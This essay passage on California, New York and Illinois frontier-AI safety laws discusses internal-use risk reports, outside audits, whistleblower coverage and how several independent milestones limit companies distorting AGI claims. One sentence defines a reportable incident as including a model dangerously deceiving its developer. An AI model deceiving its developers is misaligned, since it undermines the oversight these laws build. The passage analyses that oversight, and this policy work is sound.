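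The three laws cover models that a developer uses only internally. The developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of the risks from that use, normally every three months. This is probably the laws' most useful provision against suppression, because nobody outside the company can test such a model. But a developer can avoid reporting by not assessing the risks, unless its own framework requires an assessment.

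They also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could break this rule by exaggerating a danger as well as by hiding one. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect most honest mistakes.

Neutral administration has the best evidence behind it, which comes from Gujarat. Its main drawback is that a neutral tester may be worse than the developer at getting good work out of a model, as happened when the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing a second score obtained with the developer's settings, as the foundation later did for Astra.

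Only Illinois requires an outside audit. California and New York ask developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". An early version of New York's bill required auditors, but legislators dropped the provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

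The Illinois audit resembles the old Gujarat system more than the reformed one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These safeguards help, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The law doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's work, and DLA Piper notes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the state has no explicit right to see the unredacted report. The auditor also checks only whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not what its model can do.

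Opponents of the audit worried about who would carry it out. A Republican leader in the state senate complained that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from serving as the auditor, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports. Legislators then added competence requirements, but an industry representative still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is fair, because experts disagree more about AI safety than about soot. It is also a reason to have a second auditor repeat some of the work, since large disagreements would show how subjective the judgments were. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the auditors, according to DLA Piper, although developers would still hire them.

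Giving outsiders the right to start a review would have fixed the biggest gap in the Microsoft–OpenAI panel, which could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. Rivals could abuse this right by demanding one review after another. A deposit that challengers lose if their case proves baseless would discourage such abuse, but it would also discourage people with little money. The state laws offer outsiders only a much weaker right. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, anyone can report a "critical safety incident", but the state may ignore reports from the public. An incident generally means that somebody has been hurt or that a model has deceived its developer in a dangerous way, so a mere suspicion that a company is hiding a powerful model does not qualify.

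Whistleblowers could reveal evidence that no outside test can detect, such as an email proposing to delay an evaluation. But employees who know about a hidden milestone may also own shares whose value depends on keeping it hidden, and legal protection does not compensate them if those shares lose value. The special protections in California and Illinois cover staff responsible for handling the risk of safety incidents. They apply when an employee reasonably believes that the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law, and they cover disclosures to officials and certain colleagues, but not to the press. An accountant who learned that a company had postponed declaring AGI to avoid a payment would probably not be covered, though the states' general whistleblower laws might help.

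A planner can also use several milestones with different beneficiaries, so that no single company gains by distorting them all. Suppose each of three milestones has a 20 percent chance of a false alarm and a 30 percent chance of missing a real advance. If their errors are independent and the planner acts when at least two are declared met, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 10 percent and that of a miss to about 22 percent. But the errors are often not independent. If all three milestones rely on one developer's data, a single inflated result could trigger them all, returning the planner to error rates of 20 and 30 percent.

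Admissions against interest are especially useful for judging milestone claims. Kurzweil rejected a Turing-test result that would have won him a bet, and HAWK's designers confirmed the attack that ended their scheme. The way the state laws combine compute and revenue thresholds is less helpful, because a company can avoid most of the duties by staying below either one.

Using several milestones also helps because the best evidence comes late. A foundation could spend a little on preparation when a hidden test and a rival's admission agree, and delay irreversible steps until it sees effects in the world. It would still have to decide in advance which steps cannot wait that long.
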